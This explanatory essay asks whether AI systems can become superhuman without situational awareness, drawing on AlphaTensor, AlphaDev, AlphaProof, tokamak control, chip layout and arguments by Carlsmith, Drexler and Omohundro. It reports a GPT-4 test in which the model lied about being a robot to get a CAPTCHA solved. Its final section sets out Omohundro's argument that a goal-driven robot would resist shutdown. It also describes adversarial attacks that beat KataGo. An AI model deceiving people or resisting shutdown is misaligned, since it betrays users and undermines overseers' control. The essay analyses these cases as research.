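The standard method of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving matters because each entry can itself be a block of a larger matrix, and large blocks take much longer to multiply than to add.

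*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. The board is a *tensor*, which for 2 × 2 matrices is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube of cells. The number in cell (i, j, k) is how many times the product aᵢbⱼ still has to be added to cₖ. At the start, eight cells contain 1, one for each product in the formulas, and the other 56 contain 0.

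A move multiplies a combination of A's entries by a combination of B's entries and adds the result to some entries of C. Strassen's method begins by adding (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄), which equals a₁b₁ + a₁b₄ + a₄b₁ + a₄b₄, to c₁ and c₄. The game therefore subtracts 1 from eight cells. Two of them go from 1 to 0, and the other six go from 0 to −1, so later moves have to return those six to 0.

| Move | Multiplication | Effect on C | Non-zero cells left |
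|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 |
| 1 | (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) | add to c₁ and c₄ | 12 |
| 2 | (a₃ + a₄)b₁ | add to c₃, subtract from c₄ | 12 |
| 3 | a₁(b₂ − b₄) | add to c₂ and c₄ | 12 |
| 4 | a₄(b₃ − b₁) | add to c₁ and c₃ | 10 |
| 5 | (a₁ + a₂)b₄ | subtract from c₁, add to c₂ | 8 |
| 6 | (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂) | add to c₄ | 4 |
| 7 | (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄) | add to c₁ | 0 |

Once every cell is zero, the list of moves is a provably correct way to multiply the matrices. The player loses one point per move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the ordinary method scores −8. A player who runs out of moves loses further points, based on how many more moves it might take to clear the board.

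After five of Strassen's moves, the board has as many non-zero cells as at the start, though only two moves remain. Judging positions by the number of non-zero cells would favour the ordinary method, which clears one cell per move. AlphaTensor, the program that Fawzi and colleagues built from AlphaZero, learns to estimate how many moves remain. Even in this small game, each move involves twelve integer coefficients between −2 and 2, which gives about 244 million combinations. AlphaTensor's tree search therefore considers only a sample of moves generated by its network.

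AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1. The previous best was 49, from applying Strassen's method twice. If we apply each method repeatedly to multiply 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new one needs about 19 per cent fewer multiplications. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

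Other researchers soon reproduced or improved on parts of this work. Sun and Li (2024), in *OpenTensor*, rebuilt the program and confirmed that it could find efficient methods. Within days of the original publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced AlphaTensor's method for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 multiplications to 95. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs, found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) notes that AlphaTensor took a week to train on 64 specialised chips, and that Fawzi and colleagues did not report how long the trained program had to search.

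AlphaTensor started with no multiplication methods, but it had a lot of human help. Mathematicians had already shown that finding a method is equivalent to breaking a tensor into simple terms. Fawzi and colleagues chose the range of coefficients, generated 5 million practice puzzles with known solutions, and rewrote the board in about 100,000 equivalent forms. After AlphaTensor solved several small cases of a related problem, the researchers noticed a pattern in the solutions and proved that it worked for every size.

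In another experiment, AlphaTensor's score also included the time a finished method took on a particular chip, either an Nvidia graphics processor or one of Google's TPUs. AlphaTensor found faster methods for both chips without a description of either, and the methods tuned for one did not work as well on the other. AlphaTensor itself ran on newer TPUs, so some of its methods were tuned to hardware similar to its own. The score did not reward recognizing this similarity, because it depended on the chip being timed and not on the one running AlphaTensor.

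### AlphaDev's sorting programs

AlphaDev, another descendant of AlphaZero, writes short programs one processor instruction at a time. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes using it to look for faster ways to sort a few numbers, a step that larger sorting programs repeat many times. AlphaDev's state is the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test inputs. The score rewards correct outputs and either a short program or a fast one.

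AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers used 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program. Its program for five numbers used 42 instead of 46, and its program for four matched the human program's 28. One saving came in a step that computed the smallest of three numbers A, B and C. An earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev's program compared only A and B.

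Engineers translated the new programs into C++ and submitted them to a widely used standard library, whose maintainers accepted them after review. Sorting became up to 70 per cent faster for sequences of five numbers, but only about 1.7 per cent faster for sequences of more than 250,000.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a random search that repeatedly edits a program and usually keeps the improvements. It failed when it started from nothing. When it started from a good human program, it found fixed-length programs for three, four and five numbers that were as short as AlphaDev's, and it used less computing power. It did worse than AlphaDev on programs that handle sequences of different lengths, where a shorter program is not always faster, so AlphaDev's learning was useful for these harder programs.

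### MuZero and video compression

*MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane et al., 2022) uses MuZero to decide how much detail to discard from each frame when compressing a video. The state describes the video and the frames already compressed, and the action is a compression setting for the next frame. The aim is the best picture quality within a limit on file size.

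The designers scored each attempt as a win or a loss against MuZero's own earlier results on the same video, because some videos are much easier to compress than others and picture quality alone would be a misleading score. At the same measured quality, MuZero's files were on average 6.28 per cent smaller than those produced by the compression software's standard method. DeepMind reported an average saving of about 4 per cent after YouTube began using the system on part of its traffic.

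The training software keeps a record of MuZero's past performance, which sets the standard for the next attempt to beat. The record contains no information about what MuZero is or why YouTube wants smaller files.

### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

Mathematics is harder to turn into a game because people usually write proofs in ordinary language. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a precise formal language. Their system, AlphaProof, takes the current assumptions and remaining goals as input. Each action is a short command that applies a step of reasoning and carries a one-point penalty. If a step splits the problem into several goals, only the longest branch counts towards the score.

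A general theorem prover needs many different problems to practise on, whereas chess has one starting position. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but they were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days of computing on a single TPU, more than the 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training.

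Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and one was still untranslated at the end of the first day. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. On one problem, AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 per cent of the wrong ones. Gemini also generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, and AlphaProof trained on them for two to three days before it found a proof.

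AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five students solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 points out of 42 was equivalent to a silver medal and one point short of gold, although the students had only nine hours. On university competition problems, AlphaProof solved 56 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the best earlier system.

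Language models soon surpassed its olympiad result. In 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of the six problems in ordinary English within the students' time limit, reaching the gold-medal standard.

### Plasma and cooling

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, in the hope of generating power by nuclear fusion. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. The network takes sensor readings and the desired current, position and shape of the plasma as inputs, and sets the voltages of the coils. Its score measures how closely the plasma matches the targets. The system does not use tree search, because it must issue 10,000 commands a second.

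The network learned in a simulator and then worked on the real machine without further training. In a basic test, the average error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, within the researchers' limits of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think conventional controllers could probably do this too, but only after much more design work.

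In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control. They made it more accurate and faster at learning new tasks. Other groups have since adapted the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to a tokamak in San Diego, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related studies of several machines in Asia.

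Google's data-centre cooling system is less like a game, because it controls equipment that is already running. According to DeepMind's 2018 description, the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how different settings would affect energy use. From the settings that satisfy a list of safety rules, it picks those with the lowest predicted use. Local software checks each choice, and human operators can take over at any time. DeepMind reported that this reduced the energy used for cooling by about 30 per cent on average. In 2022 Luo and colleagues reported smaller savings, of about 9 and 13 per cent, from a related system at two commercial sites. Both sets of figures come from the developers.

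### The dispute over chip layout

Engineers designing a computer chip have to decide where to put large components, such as blocks of memory. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that places these blocks one at a time. The state is the partly filled chip and its list of connections, and an action puts the next block in a free position. The final score estimates how long and how crowded the wires will be. The researchers reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and Google used it in designing its TPUs.

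Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt unpublished parts of Google's system and compared the system with other methods. They found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older form of random search, generally gave better results. Critics also objected that nobody outside Google could check the original comparison, because it used confidential chip designs.

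Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not tested the published method, because their version had no practice on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training before it had converged. The critics countered that Google's documentation reported good results without that practice. *Nature* added a warning to the 2021 paper while it investigated, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

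Google's use of its chip-layout system is good evidence that the system produces workable layouts, but not that it beats the best alternatives, which is disputed. A fair test would run each method on the same public chip designs with similar computing power, and let Google's system practise on other chips first. AlphaTensor's results have not caused a similar dispute because anyone can count the multiplications in its methods and check that they work. Chip layouts are harder to judge because estimated wire length is only a rough guide to the quality of the finished chip.

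### The human work of closing a task

AlphaProof is weaker evidence than the other systems about what AI can do without situational awareness. Before it practised in Lean, its network learned from about 300 billion words and word fragments of code and mathematical text, which may have included material about AI. It also relied on Gemini, a general language model, for practice problems and candidate answers. AlphaProof got no extra reward for using facts about AI in its Lean proofs, but its success doesn't show that a system without such facts could have done as well.

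None of the other systems learned from text about AI. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but AlphaTensor learned only from tensors and AlphaDev only from processor instructions. The remaining systems learned from video, sensor readings, simulated plasma or chip designs. AI can therefore do valuable research and engineering without situational awareness if people can turn the work into a closed task.

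The amount of human work this takes varies widely. AlphaTensor's designers could build on an exact mathematical definition of the problem. The tokamak's designers needed a detailed simulator, and they had to know the conditions in which it was inaccurate so that they could penalise the network for entering them. In every case, people chose the problem, defined success and decided whether to use the result.

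Some of these decisions required knowledge about the AI system itself. Degrave and colleagues knew that the tokamak would need commands faster than a large network could produce them, so they used a small network to control it and a larger one only to help train the small one. The small network did not need information about this limit because its designers had already accounted for it.

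## Does the result extend to open-ended work?

In the industrial cases, people first turned the work into a closed task, and the knowledge about the AI system that this required stayed with them. Nobody can prepare the running of a business or the planning of a military campaign so completely. The argument that AI could still do such work without situational awareness has four steps:

1. Some systems are superhuman at a task without situational awareness.
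2. Superhuman competence as such therefore does not require situational awareness.
3. Open-ended tasks resemble those systems' tasks in the respects that make situational awareness dispensable.
4. AI could therefore be superhuman at open-ended tasks without situational awareness.

AlphaZero supports the first two steps of the argument, so the argument depends mostly on whether open-ended tasks resemble Go. Under the three-condition rule, an open-ended task resembles Go in the relevant sense if each fact about the system's own situation is constant, supplied from outside, or irrelevant to the best action.

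### Possible, competitive and likely

The word "could" in the conclusion covers three different claims about a superhuman system that lacks situational awareness:

- It is *possible* if someone could build it at all.
- It is *competitive* if it would do the work about as well and as cheaply as a system that has situational awareness.
- It is *likely* if developers will in fact use it for much of this work.

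An AI system without situational awareness might be able to do open-ended work without being competitive, just as a company could deliver parcels between cities by bicycle but would lose its customers to companies with lorries. Even if such a system were competitive, it could still be unlikely to be built if the cheapest way to train AI produces situational awareness whether or not the task needs it.

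In principle, a system could answer a company's mail without a model of anything by looking up the best reply to each message in a table, just as a player can win the stone game with a list of numbers. But no one could build a complete table, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The interesting claim is that people could build a system that does this work without a model, using real computers and real data.

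Evidence that such a system is competitive would weaken Carlsmith's premise that developers will have strong incentives to build strategically aware planners, but proof only that it is possible would hardly affect that premise.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than human professionals in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues beat it almost every time by training a second program, the *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary wins by leading KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a loop and then gradually surrounding the loop, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help.

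KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. This almost stopped the original adversary, but further training produced a new one that beat the updated program. The new adversary still used a loop, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested a wider range of defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three. By then the developer had added positions from two more attacks to KataGo's training, but Tseng and colleagues retrained an older adversary and again found a loop that worked.

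The table gives some of the results. Visits are the simulations that KataGo's search runs for each move.

| KataGo's training | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it included the attack | Original | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before it included the attack | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| After it included the attack (May 2023) | Original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
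| After it included the attack (May 2023) | Original | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| After further additions (2024) | Retrained | 65,536 | 56 per cent |

The knowledge KataGo lacked was mainly about Go. After training on more Go positions, KataGo defeated the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that adversaries won less often as KataGo searched more. Neither the training nor the extra search gave KataGo information about its developer or hardware. Even with the information that researchers train adversaries against published programs, KataGo would have needed to evaluate correctly whether a loop was safe.

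A different kind of self-model might have helped. A human player who knows that she misjudges loops can avoid building them, even if she never learns to judge them correctly. KataGo's value function is meant to predict KataGo's own results, but it predicted wins in games that KataGo was about to lose. It had learned to make these predictions from games against copies of itself, which had the same weakness and did not exploit it. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use.

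The attacks therefore don't undermine the claim about situational awareness, but they limit what "superhuman" means. KataGo beats people who play ordinary Go, but it can lose to a much weaker player who has studied its mistakes. A system that sets prices or plans battles will also face opponents who have a strong reason to look for its mistakes, and those opponents won't be limited to a fixed set of moves.

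### What Go provides and a company does not

Five features of Go made AlphaZero's success possible. Removing some of them would make a task harder for any system, with or without a model of itself, while removing others would make such a model useful.

| Feature of Go | Without it, the system has to | Does this call for self-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Notice changes and adapt to them | Only if the changes concern the system |
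| A perfect simulator | Learn from scarce or inaccurate data | Not directly |
| Free retries | Judge in advance what will work | Yes, about its own abilities |
| A clear score | Find out what people want | Partly, about whose wishes count |
| The player is not on the board | Deal with its own effects as a physical and social thing | Yes |

The lack of a simulator is probably the greatest obstacle to superhuman ability. Isaac King, a reader of Understanding AI, argued that the real world, like a game, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. He suggested simulating the world and training a network in the simulation. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy Lee agrees that this can work for a simple mechanical task, such as turning a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. It gets much harder when the task involves people.

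Lee's main example is Waymo, whose self-driving cars had covered 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation by 2021. The simulated distance is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. When Lee wrote, the cars crashed much less often than the average human driver but still had trouble following directions from police officers. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, Waymo would have to simulate the officer's brain as well as body.

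Some simulations also lack the facts they should start from. A government planning an invasion would need to know the enemy's hidden weapons, the morale of both armies and the likely public reaction in other countries, and it cannot run practice invasions to find out. In rocket design, engineers have to decide which details a simulator can leave out, but they most need to predict the failures they have not yet thought of. Lee writes that a program that wins at Go has won the real game, whereas one that succeeds in a simulated car has solved a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one.

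This is a good objection to training an AI for open-ended work the way AlphaZero trained for chess. It does not show that the AI needs self-knowledge, because a police officer's intentions are not facts about the car. A system that knew everything about its own training would still lack data on enemy morale.

Self-play in a simulator is the cleanest known way to train a skilled system without exposing it to information about AI. If self-play fails for open-ended work, developers have to use real-world data, and a large set of it will usually include facts about AI systems, the companies that make them and the people who use them.

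The lack of free retries is more directly relevant to self-knowledge. Suppose a company earns 10 from a contract if its AI system does the work properly and loses 20 if it does not. If the probability of success is p, accepting the contract is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, so the company should accept only if p is above two thirds. Half of the contracts on offer are of a type the system completes properly 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are of a type it completes properly 50 per cent of the time. Accepting every contract earns an average of 1 per offer, while accepting only the first type earns 3.5.

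In a game, the system could attempt each type of contract thousands of times and learn which to accept, without separately estimating its abilities. But a real company could go bankrupt before the system had learned this. For a new type of contract, the system has to predict how well it would do the work, which is self-prediction. It does not have to know that it is an AI, though this might improve the prediction.

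When a task has no score, the system has to find out whose wishes count and what those people would approve of. Some of them oversee the system, and knowing about one's overseers is part of situational awareness. But a new employee has to learn the same facts about a manager, so the system could store them as facts about the company rather than about itself.

Open-ended work differs most from a board game in that the system is part of the situation it acts on. A Go program's running costs do not affect the position, but the computing costs of a company's AI system appear in the company's accounts. Customers may treat the system's messages differently from a person's, laws may restrict what it can sign, and a rival may buy the same system.

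### Running a company for a year

Suppose the owners of a small firm ask an AI system to run it for a year. The system negotiates contracts, sets prices, hires people and pays suppliers. At least seven facts about the system itself could change which decisions are best.

| Fact about the system | Decision it affects | How people could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of work it does well | Which contracts to accept | A record of past results |
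| How fast it works and what it costs to run | Whether to hire someone for a job | Figures in the accounts |
| What it will remember next month | What to write down | An instruction to keep notes |
| Which accounts and tools it can use | Which plans are feasible | A list of permissions |
| That it is an AI | What to tell customers and who signs contracts | A policy from the firm's lawyer |
| Whether a rival uses the same system | How to set prices | Market research, if the rival's choice is known |
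| Who can correct, replace or switch it off | When to schedule work and whom to consult | A list of managers and a maintenance calendar |

The owners could supply most of this as ordinary data about "the planning system". If the calendar says that the planning system will be offline on Sunday, the system can pay the staff on Saturday, as it would if the bank closed on Sundays. It doesn't have to recognise that it is the planning system. The code that carries out its plans provides that connection, much as the code around AlphaZero's network uses the network's predictions to choose moves for the right player.

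The rival's system is a harder case. If both firms use the same system, this firm's inclination to cut prices is evidence that the rival will cut them too, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. The system can learn from a market report that the two firms bought the same product. But to infer from this what the rival will do, it has to treat its own reasoning as a sample of that product's reasoning, which comes very close to recognising itself.

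Ordinary data also works only for facts that somebody thought to supply. Suppose a customer stops replying because its mail filter has started blocking messages written by AI, and the owners' files contain nothing about the filter. To find the cause, the system has to combine a news story about such filters with the fact that an AI writes the firm's messages. It could do this in the third person, by reasoning that the planning system writes the messages and is an AI, so the filter blocks them.

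By this stage, the system has much usable information about itself. If the facts about the planning system change, its data and plans will change too. It lacks situational awareness only in that it has not identified the planning system as itself. Keeping it from doing so could be hard, because a system able to trace a missing reply to a mail filter could also notice that every plan it produces soon appears as a decision of the planning system.

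The system could therefore handle each foreseeable decision without situational awareness if people prepared the right data. This is evidence that a superhuman manager without situational awareness is possible, but much weaker evidence that one would be competitive, because the firm would have to pay people to anticipate which facts about the system will matter. A firm whose system inferred those facts itself would save that expense.

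### Why developers might build systems that know themselves

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build planners with strategic awareness, and gives the most weight to how useful such planners are. Planning with a model of the world is a powerful way to get results in new situations that offer few chances for trial and error. Selling products, running experiments and pursuing political goals all involve such situations. Strategic awareness is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and recognise the available ways to reach a goal.

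He also expects the available techniques to push developers toward systems with strategic awareness, even for tasks that do not require it. Developers have little training data for most useful tasks, so it may be most efficient to build one system that understands the world broadly and can learn each new task from a few examples. Training systems on large amounts of internet text, in particular, seems to him "ill-suited to limiting their understanding of their strategic situation".

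Finally, strategic awareness could arise as a by-product. A system that learns to predict text very well might start to plan internally without its designers expecting or detecting it. A system given one piece of information might also infer another that its designers meant to withhold.

If strategic awareness is very useful, systems without it will not be competitive. The arguments from techniques and by-products concern what developers are likely to produce, so they could be correct even if systems without strategic awareness would be fully competitive.

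All three reasons concern strategic awareness, but Ngo and colleagues also give a direct argument for expecting situational awareness. They expect that training by human feedback will often reward a system for using information about itself. They also note that a system choosing between courses of action would benefit from understanding its own capabilities, because it could then infer which is more likely to succeed. The same reasoning applies to the contract example.

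They also mention an incident from testing an early version of GPT-4. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and then told the person that it had a visual impairment. Being an AI affected which message was likely to work, and the model's written reasoning included that fact. One incident cannot show how often models reason like this, or whether the model would have sent a different message without writing that sentence.

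Carlsmith also uses the example of a robot butler. To avoid knocking over the plants, the butler needs to know where its body is. It needs to know the time to make appointments, and it has to understand its own abilities to decide which jobs to accept. Carlsmith thinks the default way to build such a machine would give it about as much situational awareness as a human butler has.

His list of facts does not quite support this conclusion, because none of them requires the butler to know who trained it. The position of the butler's body belongs in a body model, its abilities are a matter of self-prediction, and the time is not a fact about the butler. His second example, an AI assistant on somebody's computer, is stronger. The assistant would read the user's messages, browse the internet and possibly keep learning from this work. It could easily come across a description of how its developer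 trains it, and it would be difficult to prevent this without making the assistant less useful.

Carlsmith thinks some valuable tasks don't require situational awareness, and he suggests that programming and some AI safety research may be among them. He considers it worth trying to avoid situational awareness where possible. But he regards it as a fairly strong default for certain kinds of advanced AI, unless developers make an active and informed effort to prevent it.

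### Why they might not need to

People have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. They usually assume that if humans use some ability to do a task, an AI will need it too. Carlsmith considers the record of such claims "quite poor". One might have expected playing StarCraft well to require explicit high-level planning, but it is unclear whether AlphaStar does any. One might also have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little. Evolution shaped human minds under very different constraints from those on AI, so the human way of doing a task may be only one of many.

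A human manager can hardly avoid knowing that she is a person with a job, a salary and a boss, so we cannot infer that this knowledge is why she makes good decisions. That is a good reason to distrust any simple argument from human managers to artificial ones.

But the poor record concerns how a system does a task, and some self-knowledge is part of what the task is about. Whoever runs the firm must account for the cost of its planning system, just as they must account for the rent. An AI might calculate the budget by a method no human would use, but a budget that left out the cost of the AI would still be wrong. The record therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI manager could ignore such facts, though it gives more reason to doubt that the manager has to represent them in the first person.

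Carlsmith lists other reasons why an automated economy might rely on systems without planning or strategic awareness. Many tasks, such as translating text and classifying proteins, do not seem to need either. Specialised systems may need them less than general ones, just as specialised workers need to know less about the whole factory. Developers may also avoid these properties because they are dangerous, or because they could give a system a claim to moral concern.

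He also describes how a company might automate the long-term planning of its chief executive without building a single system that does all of it. One module generates plans, and another predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides an approved plan into tasks for other systems. The combined system has the goal of increasing the company's earnings by acceptable means, although no single module does.

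Eric Drexler develops a similar idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a limited task on request. Some services would build and improve others, so the collection could become very capable without a single general agent in charge.

Dividing a system into modules makes it easier to keep self-knowledge out of any one part. The module that predicts legal judgments doesn't need data on the price of its own hardware. The module that predicts earnings does need data on the whole system's costs and error rate, but it can treat these as facts about the company, so no module has to model itself.

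Carlsmith says explicitly that the modules together would plan and have strategic awareness, and that their designers would have intended this. If the earnings module can predict how switching off the company's planning software would affect the business, and the plan generator uses that prediction, the complete system has usable information about itself.

Modules also let people do some of the work, such as approving plans, which reduces the need for full automation. Carlsmith expects competition to erode this arrangement as AI gets faster and slow human decisions become a greater disadvantage. Drexler disagrees, and also questions how useful general agents would be. Carlsmith replies that many of Drexler's arguments about their usefulness concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, and that his own argument assumes neither.

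The dispute is partly about how finely people can divide open-ended work. Translating a contract is a limited service that a company can order and check. Deciding whether the company should still be in business next year depends on everything else it does, so some part of the collection has to combine the information. Carlsmith thinks many such tasks will remain, and that leaving them to people would make AI much less useful.

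### The evidence from language-model agents

The AI agents that can take on the widest range of open-ended work in 2026 are based on language models. They can write software, search the internet and carry out multi-step tasks for a user. They also learned from text that includes a lot about AI.

Researchers have become more confident that these models have some situational awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the results inconclusive, citing a 2022 study in which Perez and colleagues found that their models were unaware of at least some basic facts about themselves and their training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports clearer signs. In one test, the prompt tells an AI to reply in one language and anyone else to reply in another, and the models choose the correct language. Some models also make inferences about their situation without being prompted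 to. In 2024, Laine and colleagues built a set of tests that divides situational awareness into separate kinds of task.

Agents based on language models have therefore become more general and gained more knowledge of themselves over the same few years. This pattern has at least three possible explanations:

- Self-knowledge helps an agent with open-ended work, so training that improves the work also strengthens the self-knowledge.
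- Text from the internet teaches the models about business, science and AI at the same time, and only the first two matter for the work.
- Developers train the models to describe themselves correctly because users expect it.

All three could be true at once, and observing existing models cannot separate them, because nearly every model that could serve as an example has both general ability and exposure to text about AI, while the game-playing programs have neither.

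To separate the explanations, developers could remove all text about AI from one model's training data, replace it with an equal amount of other text, and compare the model with an unfiltered one trained on the same tasks. If the filtered model did equally well at open-ended work and still failed tests of situational awareness, that would be strong evidence that systems without self-knowledge are competitive. If it did worse, the developers would have to check that it had not just lost useful knowledge about computers. The filtered model might also infer that it is an AI from the remaining text and its own experience, as Carlsmith's point about inference suggests.

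A cheaper experiment would change what an existing agent is told about itself. Researchers could tell it, falsely, that it will lose its notes overnight, and see whether it changes its plans. This would show whether the agent uses such information in its work, but not whether a system trained in another way would need it.

Until somebody separates the two factors, language-model agents are evidence about what developers are likely to build. The method that has produced the most general agents so far also produces systems with some situational awareness. They are much weaker evidence about whether a competitive alternative exists, because few developers have tried to build one.

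### An attempt to learn without human data

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, is attempting something close to an alternative. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaZero papers, founded it after leaving DeepMind in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, and he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

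The company plans to use reinforcement learning instead of training on text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe a "superlearner" that would learn everything from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." The British government has also invested, and its *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* says the AI will learn for itself and not just repeat patterns from human data. Both sources describe an aim and were written by people with a stake in the company's success.

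If the plan works, it could produce a system with general ability that has never read about AI. A superlearner that became superhuman at open-ended work but failed every test of situational awareness would show that such systems are possible and perhaps competitive. If it became situationally aware anyway, that would suggest that self-knowledge helps with the work itself. Researchers would need new tests for either result, since a system that has learned no human language cannot answer questions about its training.

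The result would also depend on where the system learns. Huang and Lin write that it will learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation that contains no computers, developers or customers, the superlearner's ignorance of itself will be no more surprising than AlphaZero's. Its skills would still have to carry over to the real world, and Lee expects simulation to fail at that step.

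Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Silver's co-author on a paper about learning from experience, has similar doubts about simulators. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and Javed, his former student. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. An agent that kept learning in the real world would encounter evidence about its own hardware, its makers and other people's reactions to it. Training could then reward it for representing some of those facts.

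Ineffable has so far published nothing that could serve as a test. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* reports that the company announced $1.1 billion in funding in April 2026 and began using its main computing cluster in June, but had released no paper, demonstration or benchmark result. In September, Fortune (2026) still described the company in terms of its mission and its commitment to reinforcement learning. FutureSearch's median forecast for a first public result is February 2028. FutureSearch gives a 33 per cent chance that the first major result will come from games or simulated environments, and an 18 per cent chance that it will come from mathematics, where AlphaZero's descendants have already succeeded. It gives only 10 per cent to software agents, whose work would be much closer to running a company.

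## What a missing self-model means for shutdown and power-seeking

AlphaZero plays superhuman chess, but it doesn't resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, or acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would do all three unless its designers took special precautions.

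Omohundro gave a short version of the argument in a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). With its unstated assumptions filled in, it has five steps:

1. The robot has a goal, such as playing good chess, and picks the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve it.
2. If someone turns the robot off, it will play no more chess.
3. The robot's model of the world represents this, so the robot gives a very low value to any action that lets someone turn it off.
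4. Some of the robot's possible actions would prevent people from turning it off.
5. The robot therefore takes one of those actions.

AlphaZero fails at step 3. Nothing in its inputs or in the rules of chess represents being switched off, so it gives shutdown no value, high or low. If an operator reached for the plug, it would choose the same move. AlphaZero also lacks the actions in step 4, because its only actions are chess moves.

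Step 3 is easy to overlook. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) skips it, arguing that a robot should protect itself because it plays no chess once it is off. Protecting itself would serve the robot's goal, but the robot can act on this only if it represents the fact that it plays no chess when off, or has learned a habit with the same effect.

Omohundro was describing systems that are much more powerful than AlphaZero and can change their own software and hardware. Because these changes affect everything a system does afterwards, he expected virtually every such system to have "a strong drive to model itself very carefully". But a system has this reason to study its own code only if it already predicts that the code affects its results. The argument therefore explains how a rough self-model could become detailed, but not how a system with no self-model would acquire one.

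Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a stronger objection, that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. If so, the program could not, by definition, pursue them in the wider world. This is true of AlphaZero, but only because its designers limited the search to the board. A robot that searched over its possible movements in a room could have the same goal and also consider actions that affect its power plug.

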